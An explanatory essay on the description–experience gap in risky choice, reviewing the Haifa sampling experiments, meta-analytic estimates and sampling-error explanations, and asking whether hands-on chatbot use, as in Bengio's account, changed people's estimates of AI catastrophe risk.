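# The description–experience gap and changes of mind about AI risk

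## Two ways of learning about a risk, and the question about AI

The description–experience gap is a finding from the psychology of decision making that people who read the odds of a gamble tend to choose differently from people who learn the same odds by repeatedly drawing outcomes from it. The difference follows a regular pattern when one outcome is rare. Economists define the gap similarly. For Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), people act as if their preferences over risks depended on whether they learned about them from explicit descriptions or from sampling. Psychologists found the gap in the early 2000s using small gambles for money, and have since used it to interpret how people respond to vaccines, volcanoes and climate change.

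Artificial intelligence may be a newer example of the gap. For years, writers argued that advanced AI might kill everyone or cause a disaster of similar scale, and most of their readers had never used a capable system. Then chatbots arrived, many people tried them, and some of those people became more worried. The gap could explain this change if a few weeks of experience affected them much more than years of description had. Whether the research supports that explanation depends on several details, including what the researchers mean by "description" and "experience".

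### Parents, doctors and a vaccine

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) begins with a disagreement between parents and doctors. Parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough can read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever as a side effect and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. Doctors can read the same figures, but they also remember many vaccinated children, nearly all of whom were fine. If the weight people give a rare event depends on how they learnt about it, parents and doctors may disagree about the vaccination even when they accept the same figures.

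A doctor can practise for years without seeing a seizure caused by the injection. If a side effect has probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* injections is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 14,000, a doctor who has given 1,000 injections has about a 7% chance of having seen a seizure, and it takes about 9,700 injections for the chance to reach one half. Hertwig and Wulff (2021) did the same calculation for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*. At their assumed rate of 2 seizures in 10,000, a doctor would have to give 3,466 injections for an even chance of seeing at least one, and 23,024 for a 99% chance.

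The parents in the example learn about the risk through what psychologists call description, meaning words, numbers or images that someone else produced. Leaflets, photographs, warning labels and chapters of philosophical argument are all descriptions, and a description need not contain a probability. Hertwig and Wulff point out that the great advantage of description is its reach. It can cover events that have not happened yet, or that nobody will ever live through, and it spares readers from having to find out in person. Human extinction is the extreme case, since no one will ever have a record of past human extinctions to consult.

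Learning about a risk from experience means encountering its outcomes, or their absence, oneself. Hertwig, Hogarth and Lejarraga (2018) write in *Experience and description* that experience has "immediate authority" for the person who has it, and that people learn from it almost without trying. But they learn from what happened. To learn from a seizure that could have occurred but did not, the doctor has to imagine it, which is much less reliable than having a record of real outcomes.

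Description and experience are ends of a scale more than separate categories. A vivid story keeps more of the original event than a statistic does, and reading something frightening is itself an experience. Hertwig and Wulff distinguish four states of knowledge: description alone (a first-time parent with a fact sheet), experience alone (a doctor who ignores the statistics), both, and neither. They suggest the researchers in Wuhan who faced the first reports of an unknown virus as an example of the last, and concede that research on the gap can't help in that case. AI catastrophe is harder to place among the four than it looks, because many people have now used AI but nobody has experienced the catastrophe.

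### What a choice reveals and what a person says

Most of the evidence for the gap concerns rare events. In their 2004 experiments, Hertwig and colleagues counted an outcome as rare if its probability was 20% or less, a cutoff they admitted was somewhat arbitrary. By that standard, an AI catastrophe is a rare event for someone who puts its probability at 5% but not for someone who puts it at 50%. So a finding about rare events can apply to beliefs about AI risk only among people who think a catastrophe is that unlikely.

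The next distinction matters more, and discussions of AI risk often blur it. The classical way to value a gamble is to multiply each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EV = Σ *pᵢxᵢ*

Here *xᵢ* is an amount of money and *pᵢ* the chance of getting it. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, put decision weights in place of the probabilities, and the value of the outcome to the person in place of the money:

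V = Σ *π*(*pᵢ*)*v*(*xᵢ*)

The decision weight *π*(*p*) is the influence that an outcome has on a choice. Researchers infer these weights from people's choices rather than asking for them. People overweight a rare event when they choose *as if* it were more probable than it is, and underweight it when they choose as if it were less probable.

A probability judgement is the number a person gives when asked how likely something is. Hertwig and Erev (2009), in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, distinguish *overestimating* an event, which means stating too high a probability for it, from *overweighting* it, which means letting it influence choices too much.

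People can overestimate the probability of a rare event and still give it too little weight when they choose, as an experiment in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) shows. Students chose a hundred times between two unmarked buttons. One always took away 3 points. The other took away 20 points with a probability of 15% and otherwise took away nothing, so it also lost 3 points on average (0.15 × 20 = 3). Suppose that a student minds losing points in proportion to their number and gives the 20-point loss a weight of *w*. The risky button is then worth −20*w* to that student and the safe one −3, so the student will prefer the risky button only if *w* is below 0.15.

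The students pressed the risky button 74% of the time, as if the big loss were rarer than it was. In the second half of the session, Barron and Yechiam asked them after each choice how likely the big loss was on the next round. Their average answer was 27%, although the loss had occurred on about 16% of rounds so far. Someone acting on a 27% estimate would expect to lose an average of 5.4 points per press of the risky button, and so would avoid it.

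Two explanations make this less strange. People who prefer to gamble when all the options are losses would also choose the risky button, so any weight inferred from their choices depends on an assumption about how they value the outcomes. Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*. They argued that choices and beliefs are consistent once we account for many participants' belief that they could predict when the next loss was due. On either explanation, though, nobody could have predicted the students' choices from their stated probabilities, or the probabilities from the choices.

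The classic experiments on the description–experience gap measured people's choices, whereas the debate about AI risk concerns their stated judgements. A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio expresses such an estimate as the product of four probabilities. Since no one knows these for certain, he proposes averaging the product over values from, for example, a poll of experts, so every input is still someone's judgement. It is hard to think of a choice from which one could infer how much weight a person gives the risk, because one person's decision to use or avoid a chatbot scarcely changes the risk to humanity.

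### The conjecture about AI

The case for worrying about AI was in print well before most people could talk to a capable AI system. *Human Compatible*, a prominent 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned of losing control of machines more capable than their makers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Mannie (2023), writing for Global News, reported that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months, and that at least 1,000 technology leaders and AI experts then called for a moratorium on models stronger than GPT-4. Some stated probabilities of catastrophe rose over the same period. The conjecture is that hands-on use, a person's own interaction with an AI system, changed minds that books and papers had not.

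Bengio's own story fits this pattern very well. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), he recalled reading Russell's book before publication. He followed the arguments and became more aware of the risk, but still believed that AI research was on a good path. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and he revised his estimate to 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence. His concern grew through the winter and spring, and he signed the letter asking for more caution about systems beyond GPT-4. Time described his reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral".

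But the number that Bengio revised is a date. He gives no probability of catastrophe from before ChatGPT to compare with one from after it, and a person can move the date forward a long way without changing their estimate of the odds of disaster. He had also spent more than two years on a method that he thought might supply the reasoning abilities that systems like ChatGPT lacked, so the chatbot's answers meant something to him that they would not have meant to a newcomer who typed the same questions. After the shock, he read more about AI safety and then concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. Description comes both before and after the experience in his account, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to his final worry.

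Most people who tried a chatbot that winter were in a similar position. Newspapers were full of the subject, so people had far more to read about AI in the same months that they gained experience of it. The conjecture predicts a rise in concern during those months, but so does the hypothesis that reading alone raised concern.

### Size and direction

The conjecture combines two claims. The size claim is that hands-on use changes people's estimates of catastrophe risk more than written arguments do. The direction claim is that hands-on use raises those estimates. If *e*₀ is a person's initial estimate, *e*ᵣ the estimate after reading and *e*ᵤ the estimate after use, the size claim is that |*e*ᵤ − *e*₀| > |*e*ᵣ − *e*₀|, and the direction claim is that *e*ᵤ > *e*₀.

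An invented example shows how easily either the size claim or the direction claim can be true while the other is false. A woman starts at 10%. Reading would take her to 12%, but an afternoon with a chatbot that contradicts itself when telling a simple story takes her to 3%, so the size claim is true of her but the direction claim is false. Her brother also starts at 10%, but the same reading would take him to 20% and his afternoon with the chatbot takes him to 12%, so only the direction claim is true of him.

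If using AI raises half of a group's estimates by ten points and lowers the other half by ten, the average stays the same, and a survey that reports only averages will seem to show that experience had no effect, even though everyone's estimate changed. A test of the size claim therefore has to measure how far each person's estimate moved, regardless of direction, while a test of the direction claim has to keep the sign of each change.

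Another difficulty with the size claim is people's prior exposure. By late 2022, someone like Bengio had already absorbed the main arguments, so one more book would probably have added little, while the chatbot was new to him. Comparing the two is therefore not a fair test of whether description or experience has the stronger effect. A fair test would give both to people who had encountered neither.

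Experience of a real danger can make people calmer or more alarmed. Hertwig and Wulff give the example of South Korea. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests and six nuclear tests between 1984 and March 2020, and most South Koreans learnt not to worry about news of another. Yet the country reacted quickly and forcefully to Covid-19, and many observers traced that to a 2015 outbreak of a related disease, Middle East respiratory syndrome, which the authorities had handled badly. This is an interpretation after the fact, not an experiment, but if it is right, experience had a large effect both times, calming people where no harm had come and alarming them after it had. Hertwig and Erev similarly argue that people who live with a rare risk usually see nothing happen and worry too little, but when the event does strike, they worry more than its probability warrants. The extreme case is called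 the "hot-stove effect", after the cat that sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids even cold ones.

This is a problem for the conjecture about AI. The doctor in the vaccination example has more experience than the parents, and that experience makes the doctor *less* worried about seizures. If an ordinary, helpful conversation with a chatbot is like an injection that causes no seizure, we would expect millions of such conversations to make the public less worried about an AI catastrophe. Bengio himself remarks that people have no past dealings with machines smarter than themselves from which to gather statistics on what is safe. If conversations with chatbots are to make people more worried, users must learn something from them other than how often disasters happen. Going by Bengio's account, users probably form a new idea of how capable the systems already are, but they still need an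 argument to get from that to a higher estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

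## The choice experiments that found the gap

Until the early 2000s, most of what researchers knew about risky choice came from studies that told people the odds. Hertwig and colleagues report that Elke Weber, Sharoni Shafir and Ann-Renée Blais reviewed earlier studies of choices between a sure amount and a two-outcome gamble worth the same on average, and that all 226 choices relied on descriptions. Participants typically saw the amounts and probabilities as numbers or on a pie chart, chose once, and seldom found out what the gamble paid. Researchers needed a task without descriptions to test whether people choose differently when they learn the odds from experience.

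### Buttons instead of odds

In the sampling version of the task, a participant sees two buttons on a computer screen. Each button stands for a gamble the participant knows nothing about. Clicking a button displays a random outcome from its gamble, such as a 4 or a 0. These draws are free, pay nothing, and don't change the odds of later draws. The participant can click as often as they like, in any order. When they feel they know enough, they pick one button, and a final draw from that gamble determines what they earn.

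Two other versions drop the free draws, so every click counts for money. With partial feedback, participants see only what the button they pressed has paid, so learning about an unfamiliar button means giving up a press of the one that seems better so far. With full feedback, they also see what the other button would have paid, so they can learn about both without giving anything up. Barron and Yechiam's hundred-round experiment was a feedback task.

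Barron and Erev (2003), in *Small feedback‐based decisions and their limited correspondence to description‐based decisions*, used feedback to test a well-known problem that Kahneman and Tversky had posed with written odds. One option pays 3 for sure, and the other pays 4 with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3.2. Only 20% of Kahneman and Tversky's participants chose the gamble. Barron and Erev's participants, who learnt by pressing buttons and seeing the results, chose it in an average of 63% of trials. This difference would arise if people give the rare outcome, the 20% chance of getting nothing, too much weight when they read the odds and too little when they learn from feedback.

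But the two groups also differed in that Kahneman and Tversky's participants chose once, whereas Barron and Erev's chose repeatedly. A person who will play a gamble many times has less reason to worry about any single bad draw, so the contrast could have come entirely from repetition rather than from how people learnt the odds.

### A hundred students and six problems

The sampling version separates the two explanations, because participants learn from many draws but make only one choice that counts. Hertwig and colleagues gave it to 100 students at the Technion, a university in Haifa, using six problems from Barron and Erev's study. Half the students read the odds on a screen, and half clicked to sample outcomes. Each student worked on three of the problems, so every percentage in the table below comes from 25 people. The researchers paid each student $4.50 for turning up and 2 cents per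 point won.

The table gives the share of students who chose the option with the higher average payoff. If an option's listed outcome has a probability below 100%, its other outcome is zero.

| Problem | Higher-value option | Other option | Rare outcome | Read the odds | Sampled | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% chance of 4 | 3 for sure | 0 (20%) | 36% | 88% | +52 |
| 2 | 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 4 (20%) | 64% | 44% | −20 |
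| 3 | Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | −32 (10%) | 64% | 28% | −36 |
| 4 | Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 0 (20%) | 28% | 56% | +28 |
| 5 | 10% chance of 32 | 3 for sure | 32 (10%) | 48% | 20% | −28 |
| 6 | 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 32 (2.5%) | 64% | 12% | −52 |

The differences average 36 percentage points in absolute size. Hertwig and colleagues had predicted the direction of each one by assuming that people who sample give rare outcomes less weight. In Problem 1 the rare outcome is a disappointment, so giving it less weight should make the gamble more popular among samplers, and it did. In Problem 6 the rare outcome is a prize, and 12% of samplers chose the option that contains it, compared with 64% of readers. All six differences went in the predicted direction, though the one in Problem 2 was small enough to be due to chance.

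Repetition can't explain these results, since nobody in either group made a series of paid choices. The sampling group's percentages also had a correlation of 0.93 with Barron and Erev's across problems.

Problem 3 most resembles a rare disaster. Students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so the sure loss is slightly better. Of the 25 students who read the odds, 16 took the sure loss, much as people buy insurance. Of the 25 who sampled instead, only 7 took it.

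The groups were small, so the margin of error on the 36-percentage-point difference in Problem 3 is about 26 percentage points in either direction. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that the difference exists than of how big it is. The stakes were also small, and losing 32 points cost a participant 64 cents.

Problem 2 offers the same amounts as Problem 1 at a quarter of the probability, so 80% becomes 20% and 100% becomes 25%. Under expected utility theory, in which people multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, anyone who prefers the chance of 4 in one problem should prefer it in the other. Among the students who read the odds, the share choosing the 4 rose from 36% in Problem 1 to 64% in Problem 2, where the other option was no longer certain. Psychologists call the extra appeal of a sure thing the certainty effect. Among those who sampled, the share choosing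 the 4 fell from 88% to 44%. Barron and Erev had found the same reversal with feedback, which suggests that a "sure" outcome has no special appeal for people who know only that it has come up every time so far.

### What it means to overweight a 10% chance

The students who read the odds in Problem 3 chose roughly as prospect theory predicts. The original 1979 paper described how decision weights depart from probabilities, and Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, supplied a formula. For a gamble with a single possible loss, the weight of a loss with probability *p* is

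π(*p*) = *p*^δ / [*p*^δ + (1 − *p*)^δ]^(1/δ)

The number δ controls how much the weights differ from the probabilities. If δ is 1, the weight equals *p*. Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for losses was 0.69. For a 10% chance, 0.1^0.69 is about 0.204 and 0.9^0.69 is about 0.930. They add up to 1.134, and raising that to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.200. The weight is therefore 0.204 / 1.200, or about 0.17.

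A person who fits the formula treats a described 10% chance of a loss as if it were 17%. They overweight rarer losses proportionally more, treating a 1% chance as about 4%, but underweight likely ones, treating a 90% chance as about 77%. Economists and psychologists have used the overweighting of small chances to explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

In Problem 3, a weight of 0.17 makes the gamble feel like an average loss of 5.4 points (0.17 × 32), which is worse than the sure loss of 3. This assumes that losing 32 points feels 32 times as bad as losing one. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that it feels somewhat less bad, with the pain of a loss growing as the amount raised to the power 0.88. On their scale, a loss of 32 counts as 21.1 and a loss of 3 as 2.63. The gamble then comes to about 3.6 (0.17 × 21.1), so the sure loss is still the better choice. With an accurate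 weight of 0.10, the gamble would come to only 2.1, and the same person would take it.

The two options break even at a weight of about 0.125. Going by this formula, the 16 readers who took the sure loss gave the large loss a weight above 0.125, and the 18 samplers who gambled gave it a weight below that. But a sampler who gave it a weight of 0.11 would also gamble, despite slightly overweighting its 0.10 probability. The break-even weight falls below 0.10 only if losses feel proportional to their size. It is then 3/32, or about 0.094, and every gambler must be underweighting the large loss. Problem 3 is good evidence that samplers gave the large loss less weight than readers did, but whether they gave it a weight below 0.10 depends on what we assume about how losses feel.

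"Underweighting" here is also measured against the true odds, which samplers never saw. They may have weighed their own draws sensibly and still given too little weight to the rare loss, since small samples often miss rare outcomes and people rely heavily on their most recent draws.

### Birds, bees and decks of cards

In *Predicting Risk Sensitivity in Humans and Lower Animals* (2004), Weber, Shafir and Blais came to the same contrast through research on foraging. A bird or an insect can't read the odds of finding food in a patch of flowers, so it always chooses from experience. Hertwig and colleagues cite a 1991 study in which the biologist Leslie Real concluded that bumblebees "underperceive rare events and overperceive common events". Weber and her co-authors wanted to know whether people would choose more like animals if they also had to learn the odds by trying.

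These experiments used cards instead of buttons. People chose between two decks, one offering a sure amount and the other a gamble with the same average payoff. In one experiment, they drew from both decks, putting each card back, until they knew which deck they wanted for a draw that paid real money. In another, they saw pie charts of what the decks contained. Weber's *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) lists the share of people who took the sure amount in each experiment.

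| Sure amount | Gamble | Saw the pie charts | Sampled the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10% chance of $10 | 40% | 68% |
| $3 | 50% chance of $6 | 25% | 39% |
| $9 | 90% chance of $10 | 72% | 24% |
| $1 | 50% chance of $2 | 24% | 58% |
| $6 | 50% chance of $12 | 45% | 42% |

The two pairs with a rare outcome both fit the pattern from Haifa. In the $9 pair, one deck held 50 cards worth $9 each, and the other held 45 cards worth $10 and 5 worth nothing. Most people who saw the pie charts took the sure $9, while three-quarters of those who had drawn from the decks chose the gamble. In the first pair, the rare outcome is a $10 prize, and the people who sampled were *less* inclined to gamble than those who saw the pie charts.

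The fourth pair is hard to explain by rare events alone. A fifty-fifty chance of $2 has no rare outcome, yet the share taking the sure dollar differs by 34 points between the two experiments. Weber and colleagues explained choices from experience without mentioning rarity, arguing that people who sample respond to the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a gamble's outcomes divided by their average. The 10% chance of $10 and the 90% chance of $10 have the same standard deviation, $3, but their averages are $1 and $9, so their coefficients are 3 and 0.33. The three even gambles all have a coefficient of 1.

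In the sampling column, the sure amount is indeed most popular where the coefficient is 3 (68%), least popular where it is 0.33 (24%), and in between for the even gambles (39%, 58% and 42%). The pie-chart column doesn't follow that order. The coefficient of variation therefore accounts for these results fairly well without decision weights. But it doesn't explain why responses to the three even gambles differed so much when their coefficients are the same, and five pairs are too few to choose between the two theories. For a gamble that usually pays out and occasionally fails, both theories predict that people who have sampled it will be more willing to take it than people who have read about it.

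### How large the gap is across studies

By 2018 there were enough experiments to estimate the gap properly. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) collected 80 data sets that used the sampling task. In them, 4,400 people made about 45,000 choices from experience, and some 2,200 people made about 31,000 from description. The researchers had the raw data for nearly all of these studies, so they could compare individual choices instead of relying on published averages.

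Wulff and colleagues measured the gap in two ways. The simpler measure is how much more often, in percentage points, people who sampled chose the option that underweighting the rare outcome should favour than people who read descriptions did. For the other, they predicted each choice using prospect theory, with parameters estimated from described gambles, and calculated how much less often the predictions were right for people who sampled. In the table, a positive number means a gap in the expected direction. The feedback rows come from a smaller set of partial-feedback studies that they analysed for comparison.

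| Task and measure | Sure option against gamble | Gamble against gamble | All choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, rare-outcome measure | 19.7 | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| Sampling, prospect-theory measure | 20.1 | 7.5 | 13.4 |
| Partial feedback, rare-outcome measure | 22.8 | 7.9 | 21.4 |
| Partial feedback, prospect-theory measure | 20.2 | 1.1 | 18.6 |

Hertwig and Wulff later gave slightly different figures for the sampling task, and people who cite the gap often see those first. They put the gap at 18.7 points when one option is safe and 7 points when both are risky. They credited these numbers to the 2018 review, but its tables have the values above. They also reported an average gap of 13.3 points for rare outcomes, those with a probability of 5% or less. The discrepancy is minor when one option is safe, but when both are risky it is the difference between a modest gap and hardly any.

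On any of these figures, the typical gap is much smaller than the 36 points of 2004, and it is less consistent. Wulff and colleagues found a gap in the expected direction in 21 of 33 data sets using the simpler measure, and in 29 of 35 using prospect theory. They found some sign that journals had favoured positive results, but correcting for this did not change their estimates.

The difference between the columns is the most important result in the review. One likely reason is that when both options are gambles, both often contain a fairly rare outcome. In Problem 2 from Haifa, the choice is between a 20% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 3. Someone who gives too little weight to both prizes may well have the same preference as someone who weighs them correctly. The prospect-theory measure takes both outcomes into account, while the simpler measure uses only the rarer one. This may be why the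 two measures disagree most about this kind of choice in the sampling task.

There is some reason to doubt that the gap is so small when both options are gambles. Two 2016 studies, both designed to measure decision weights, supplied 56% of those choices. In the 2004 experiment, the gap averaged 36 points both in the four problems with a sure option and in the two without one, though two problems, with gaps of 20 and 52 points, are limited evidence.

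The mix of problems also explains why the gap on the simpler measure was twice as large with partial feedback as with sampling (21.4 points against 9.7). In the feedback studies, 86% of the choices included a sure option, compared with 28% in the sampling studies. When Wulff and colleagues compared only choices between a sure option and a gamble with a rare outcome, both tasks gave gaps of more than 20 points.

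The gap was larger for rarer outcomes, as the theory requires. When one option was safe, the gap on the simpler measure was 23.5 points for the rarer outcomes and 17.1 points for those with probabilities above about 15%. Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference, which partly weakens the complaint about 64-cent stakes. But nobody has run the experiment with a loss that would ruin the participant, so we can infer little from these results about how the gap behaves when the stakes are enormous.

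### When the rare outcome is a harm

When a harm is rare, people who sample the risk act less worried about it than people who read the odds. In Problem 3, 72% of samplers accepted the chance of a large loss, compared with 36% of readers. The gap doesn't seem limited to that problem or to gains. Wulff and colleagues found that it was about the same size for losses as for gains on the simpler measure, and larger for losses on the prospect-theory measure.

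Experience can also make people more cautious, when the harm is common. Problem 4 offered a choice between a sure loss of 3 and an 80% chance of losing 4. Sampling doubled the share of students who took the sure loss, from 28% to 56%. Those who sampled had seen the loss come up repeatedly and gave little weight to the chance of avoiding it. A person who thinks a disaster is unlikely and one who thinks it is nearly certain should therefore expect sampling to push their choices in opposite directions.

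Weber applied the result for rare harms to climate change. She argued that people who judge global warming by their own experience will think the risk is low, because when she wrote in 2006, serious and noticeable harm from it was still unlikely in many parts of the world. Even farmers and fishermen, whose living depends on the weather, might not see enough harm to become alarmed. Her argument goes beyond the gambling experiments, which measured choices and not worry, and she writes that sampling "presumably" lowers the perceived risk.

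Yet she also believed that personal experience makes people feel at risk more effectively than an expert's statistical summary does, provided they encounter the bad consequences themselves, usually more than once. Her example was climate scientists, some of whom had done research in the Arctic and on Pacific islands where the effects of climate change were already visible. She thought this was one reason for their greater concern, along with better data and training that taught them to trust it.

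## Why sampled rare events count for little in choices but not in stated probabilities

People who learn about a gamble by sampling it usually stop early. The students in Haifa could click as often as they liked, but Hertwig and colleagues report a median of 15 draws per problem, or about seven from each button. They suggest that short-term memory may set this limit, since people can hold only about seven items in mind. A sample that small often contains no rare event, which is the simplest explanation for the gap.

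### Samples that miss the rare event

In Problem 5, one button paid 32 points with a probability of 10%. The median student drew from that button seven times, and 18 of the 25 students never saw the prize. The chance of missing it in seven draws is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, calculated the same way as for the doctor who never sees a seizure. If everyone had drawn exactly seven times, we would expect about 12 students to miss it. The extra misses probably came partly from chance and partly from students who stopped sooner.

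People who see a rare event in a small sample tend to see it at more than its true rate. If a loss has a 10% chance, someone who draws seven times will see it either never or at least 14% of the time. About 48% of people will never see it, 37% will see it once, and 15% will see it more than once. Averaged over everyone, the rate is still 10%.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree in larger samples. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble in which an event has a 10% chance of occurring on each draw. Of these people, 285 would see the event twice, matching its true probability, 323 would see it more often, and 392 would see it once or never.

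The students' choices followed what they had seen. Across the six problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. When the rare outcome was good, these students chose the option containing it 23% of the time, compared with 58% for students who saw it at least as often as expected. When it was bad, the figures were 92% and 50%. In Problem 3, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, but only 6 of the other 13 (46%) did. That is not far from the 36% of readers who gambled, so students who saw the loss at least as often as expected may have treated it much as readers did.

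The 78% figure probably overstates how often small samples underrepresent rare outcomes. In Problems 1 and 4, where the rare outcome had a 20% chance, 49 of 50 students saw it less often than expected. Random draws would almost never produce this result. In the other four problems, 68% of students saw the rare outcome less often than expected.

### Recent draws count for more

Someone who has seen a rare event can still give it little weight if it happened a while ago. To test this, Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws from each button into an earlier and a later half. Using each half separately, they predicted that the student would choose the button with the higher average payoff. Predictions from the later draws were correct for 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the earlier draws and about 50% for guessing.

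Hertwig and colleagues later built a model of how this could happen. As Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, describe it, a person keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth. After each draw, the new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and the latest outcome. A simple version is

V(new) = V(old) + *a*(*x* − V(old))

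Here *x* is the latest outcome, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how far one outcome moves the estimate. If *a* is 0.2, the latest outcome has a weight of 0.2, the one before it has 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the outcome *k* draws before the latest has 0.2 × 0.8ᵏ.

Suppose pressing a button takes away 100 points with a probability of 5% and otherwise does nothing, for an average loss of 5 points. A person who has seen no losses values the button at 0. After the first loss, the estimate falls to −20, four times the average loss. If the next presses are harmless, the estimate recovers to −16, then −12.8, and reaches −4.2 after seven of them. The loss then has a weight of 0.042, below its probability of 0.05, and the weight keeps shrinking until the next loss.

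At any moment, there is about a 70% chance (0.95⁷) that none of the last seven draws was a loss. So this person underweights the loss most of the time and overweights it shortly after it happens. Larger samples don't solve the problem, because a loss is still unlikely to be among the latest few draws.

### Hot stoves and extreme outcomes

The exaggeration after a loss fades only if the person keeps seeing the risky button's results. Suppose the other button always takes away 6 points. The risky button is slightly better, since it loses 5 on average, but someone who has just lost 100 points on it values it at −20 and switches to the sure loss. If they see only the results of the button they press, their estimate of the risky one stays at −20. If they see both buttons' results, six rounds in which the risky button takes nothing will raise their estimate to −5.2, and they will switch back.

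The hot-stove effect arises because people avoid a button that seems worse than it is, and so never discover their mistake, while they keep pressing one that seems better than it is until they learn otherwise. With rare prizes, the effect adds to the gap, since a button that pays nothing nine times out of ten will put many people off before they see the prize. With rare harms, it narrows the gap, because it leaves people who have suffered the harm too cautious. The effect should matter less in the sampling task, where people can try a button again without losing anything.

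Disasters are extreme as well as rare, and people tend to remember the best and worst outcomes they have met, which could make up for the rarity. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, tested this with 250 students at the University of Alberta, who chose repeatedly between pictures of doors and saw the outcomes of both doors each time. One group's risky doors had a 10% chance of winning or losing 40 points and otherwise gave zero, so the rare outcome was also the most extreme. The other group's risky doors had a 90% chance of winning or losing 40 points, so the rare outcome was zero, which was not extreme. The alternative was always a sure amount equal to the risky door's average.

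The table shows how often students took the risky door in the second half of the session.

| | Rare outcome is not extreme | Rare outcome is extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Rare outcome is worse than the sure amount | 91% | 79% |
| Rare outcome is better than the sure amount | 7% | 24% |

Students gave rare outcomes more weight when they were extreme, but not nearly enough to cancel the effect of rarity. They still accepted a 10% chance of the worst loss in the game 79% of the time. The hot-stove effect can't explain this, since they saw both doors' results on every round. Mason and colleagues reproduced the general pattern by assuming that students recalled three random past outcomes, which would miss a 10% event 73% of the time, and chose the door with the better average.

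The evidence for extremeness is weaker than the evidence for rarity. Each row of the table compares one group's choices about gains with the other group's choices about losses, so a general preference for gambling with gains would produce the same differences. Prospect theory usually predicts the opposite preference, so the extreme-outcome explanation is more believable, but the design can't separate the two explanations. The worst outcome was only 40 points, and we don't know how much more weight people would give to something terrible.

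### How much of the gap is sampling error?

Hertwig and colleagues concluded in 2004 that psychology needed two theories of risky choice, one for description and one for experience. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar disagreed. In 2006 they reanalysed the Haifa choices using the outcomes each student had drawn instead of the true odds. Prospect theory, which describes how people respond to written odds, then fitted the choices of people who had sampled. If that is right, samplers and readers weigh probabilities the same way but choose differently because they have different information.

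Aydogan and Gao (2020) explain in *Experience and rationality under risk* that averaging over people can also create a gap when no individual's weighting has changed. Suppose a loss has a probability of 10%, but half the samplers never see it and the other half see it in 20% of their draws. Tversky and Kahneman's formula for losses gives these rates weights of 0 and about 0.26, which average 0.13. The same formula gives the stated 10% a weight of 0.17. The samplers as a group therefore seem to give the loss less weight than readers do, even though everyone follows the same rule.

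Hadar and Fox tested their explanation on 111 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each student drew ten times from each option in the Haifa problems and then chose between them, with no real money at stake. When choosing, some students saw button labels that listed only the outcomes they had drawn, while others saw labels that listed every possible outcome, without probabilities. The results below are for Problem 3, the choice between losing 3 points for sure and a 10% chance of losing 32, with the groups combined.

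| What the student knew about the 32-point loss | Students who took the sure loss |
|---|---|
| Never drew it, and the label left it out | 1 of 16 |
| Never drew it, but the label listed it | 14 of 26 |
| Drew it at least once | 48 of 69 |

Nearly all the students who didn't know a large loss was possible gambled, which was sensible given what they knew. Merely mentioning that loss led about half to take the sure loss instead. This kind of underweighting comes from not knowing that an outcome is possible, and a brief mention can correct it. It can't apply to someone who has already heard that AI might cause a catastrophe, however many harmless conversations they have had with AI.

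Samplers can also be unsure whether an outcome they have always seen is certain. In a second experiment, Hadar and Fox gave 68 students a choice between 3 points for sure and an 80% chance of 4. When this problem came first, 73% took the sure 3, much like people who read a description of the options. When it came after a problem in which both options sometimes paid nothing, only 29% did. These students had presumably learnt to suspect that the button that had always paid 3 might pay nothing next time. The suspicion need not be strong, since Hadar and Fox calculated that a typical person would prefer an 80% chance of 4 to a 94% chance of 3.

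In *Are Probabilities Overweighted or Underweighted When Rare Outcomes Are Experienced (Rarely)?*, Ungemach, Chater and Stewart (2009) gave samplers a perfectly representative sample to see whether the gap would disappear, and still found underweighting. They concluded that the existing explanations, mainly small samples and recency, could not fully account for the underweighting. Hadar and Fox read the same result differently. In their summary, participants drew forty times from each option with no sampling error, and the gap "diminished markedly" but did not disappear completely.

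Aydogan and Gao had 43 students in Rotterdam draw every ball from virtual urns of 20 balls each, while another 45 read a description of the contents. They had already measured how much each student valued different sums of money, so they could offer a choice between a bet on the urn and a sure amount that a student who weighted probabilities accurately would find equally good. Any preference between the two meant that the student was overweighting or underweighting the probabilities.

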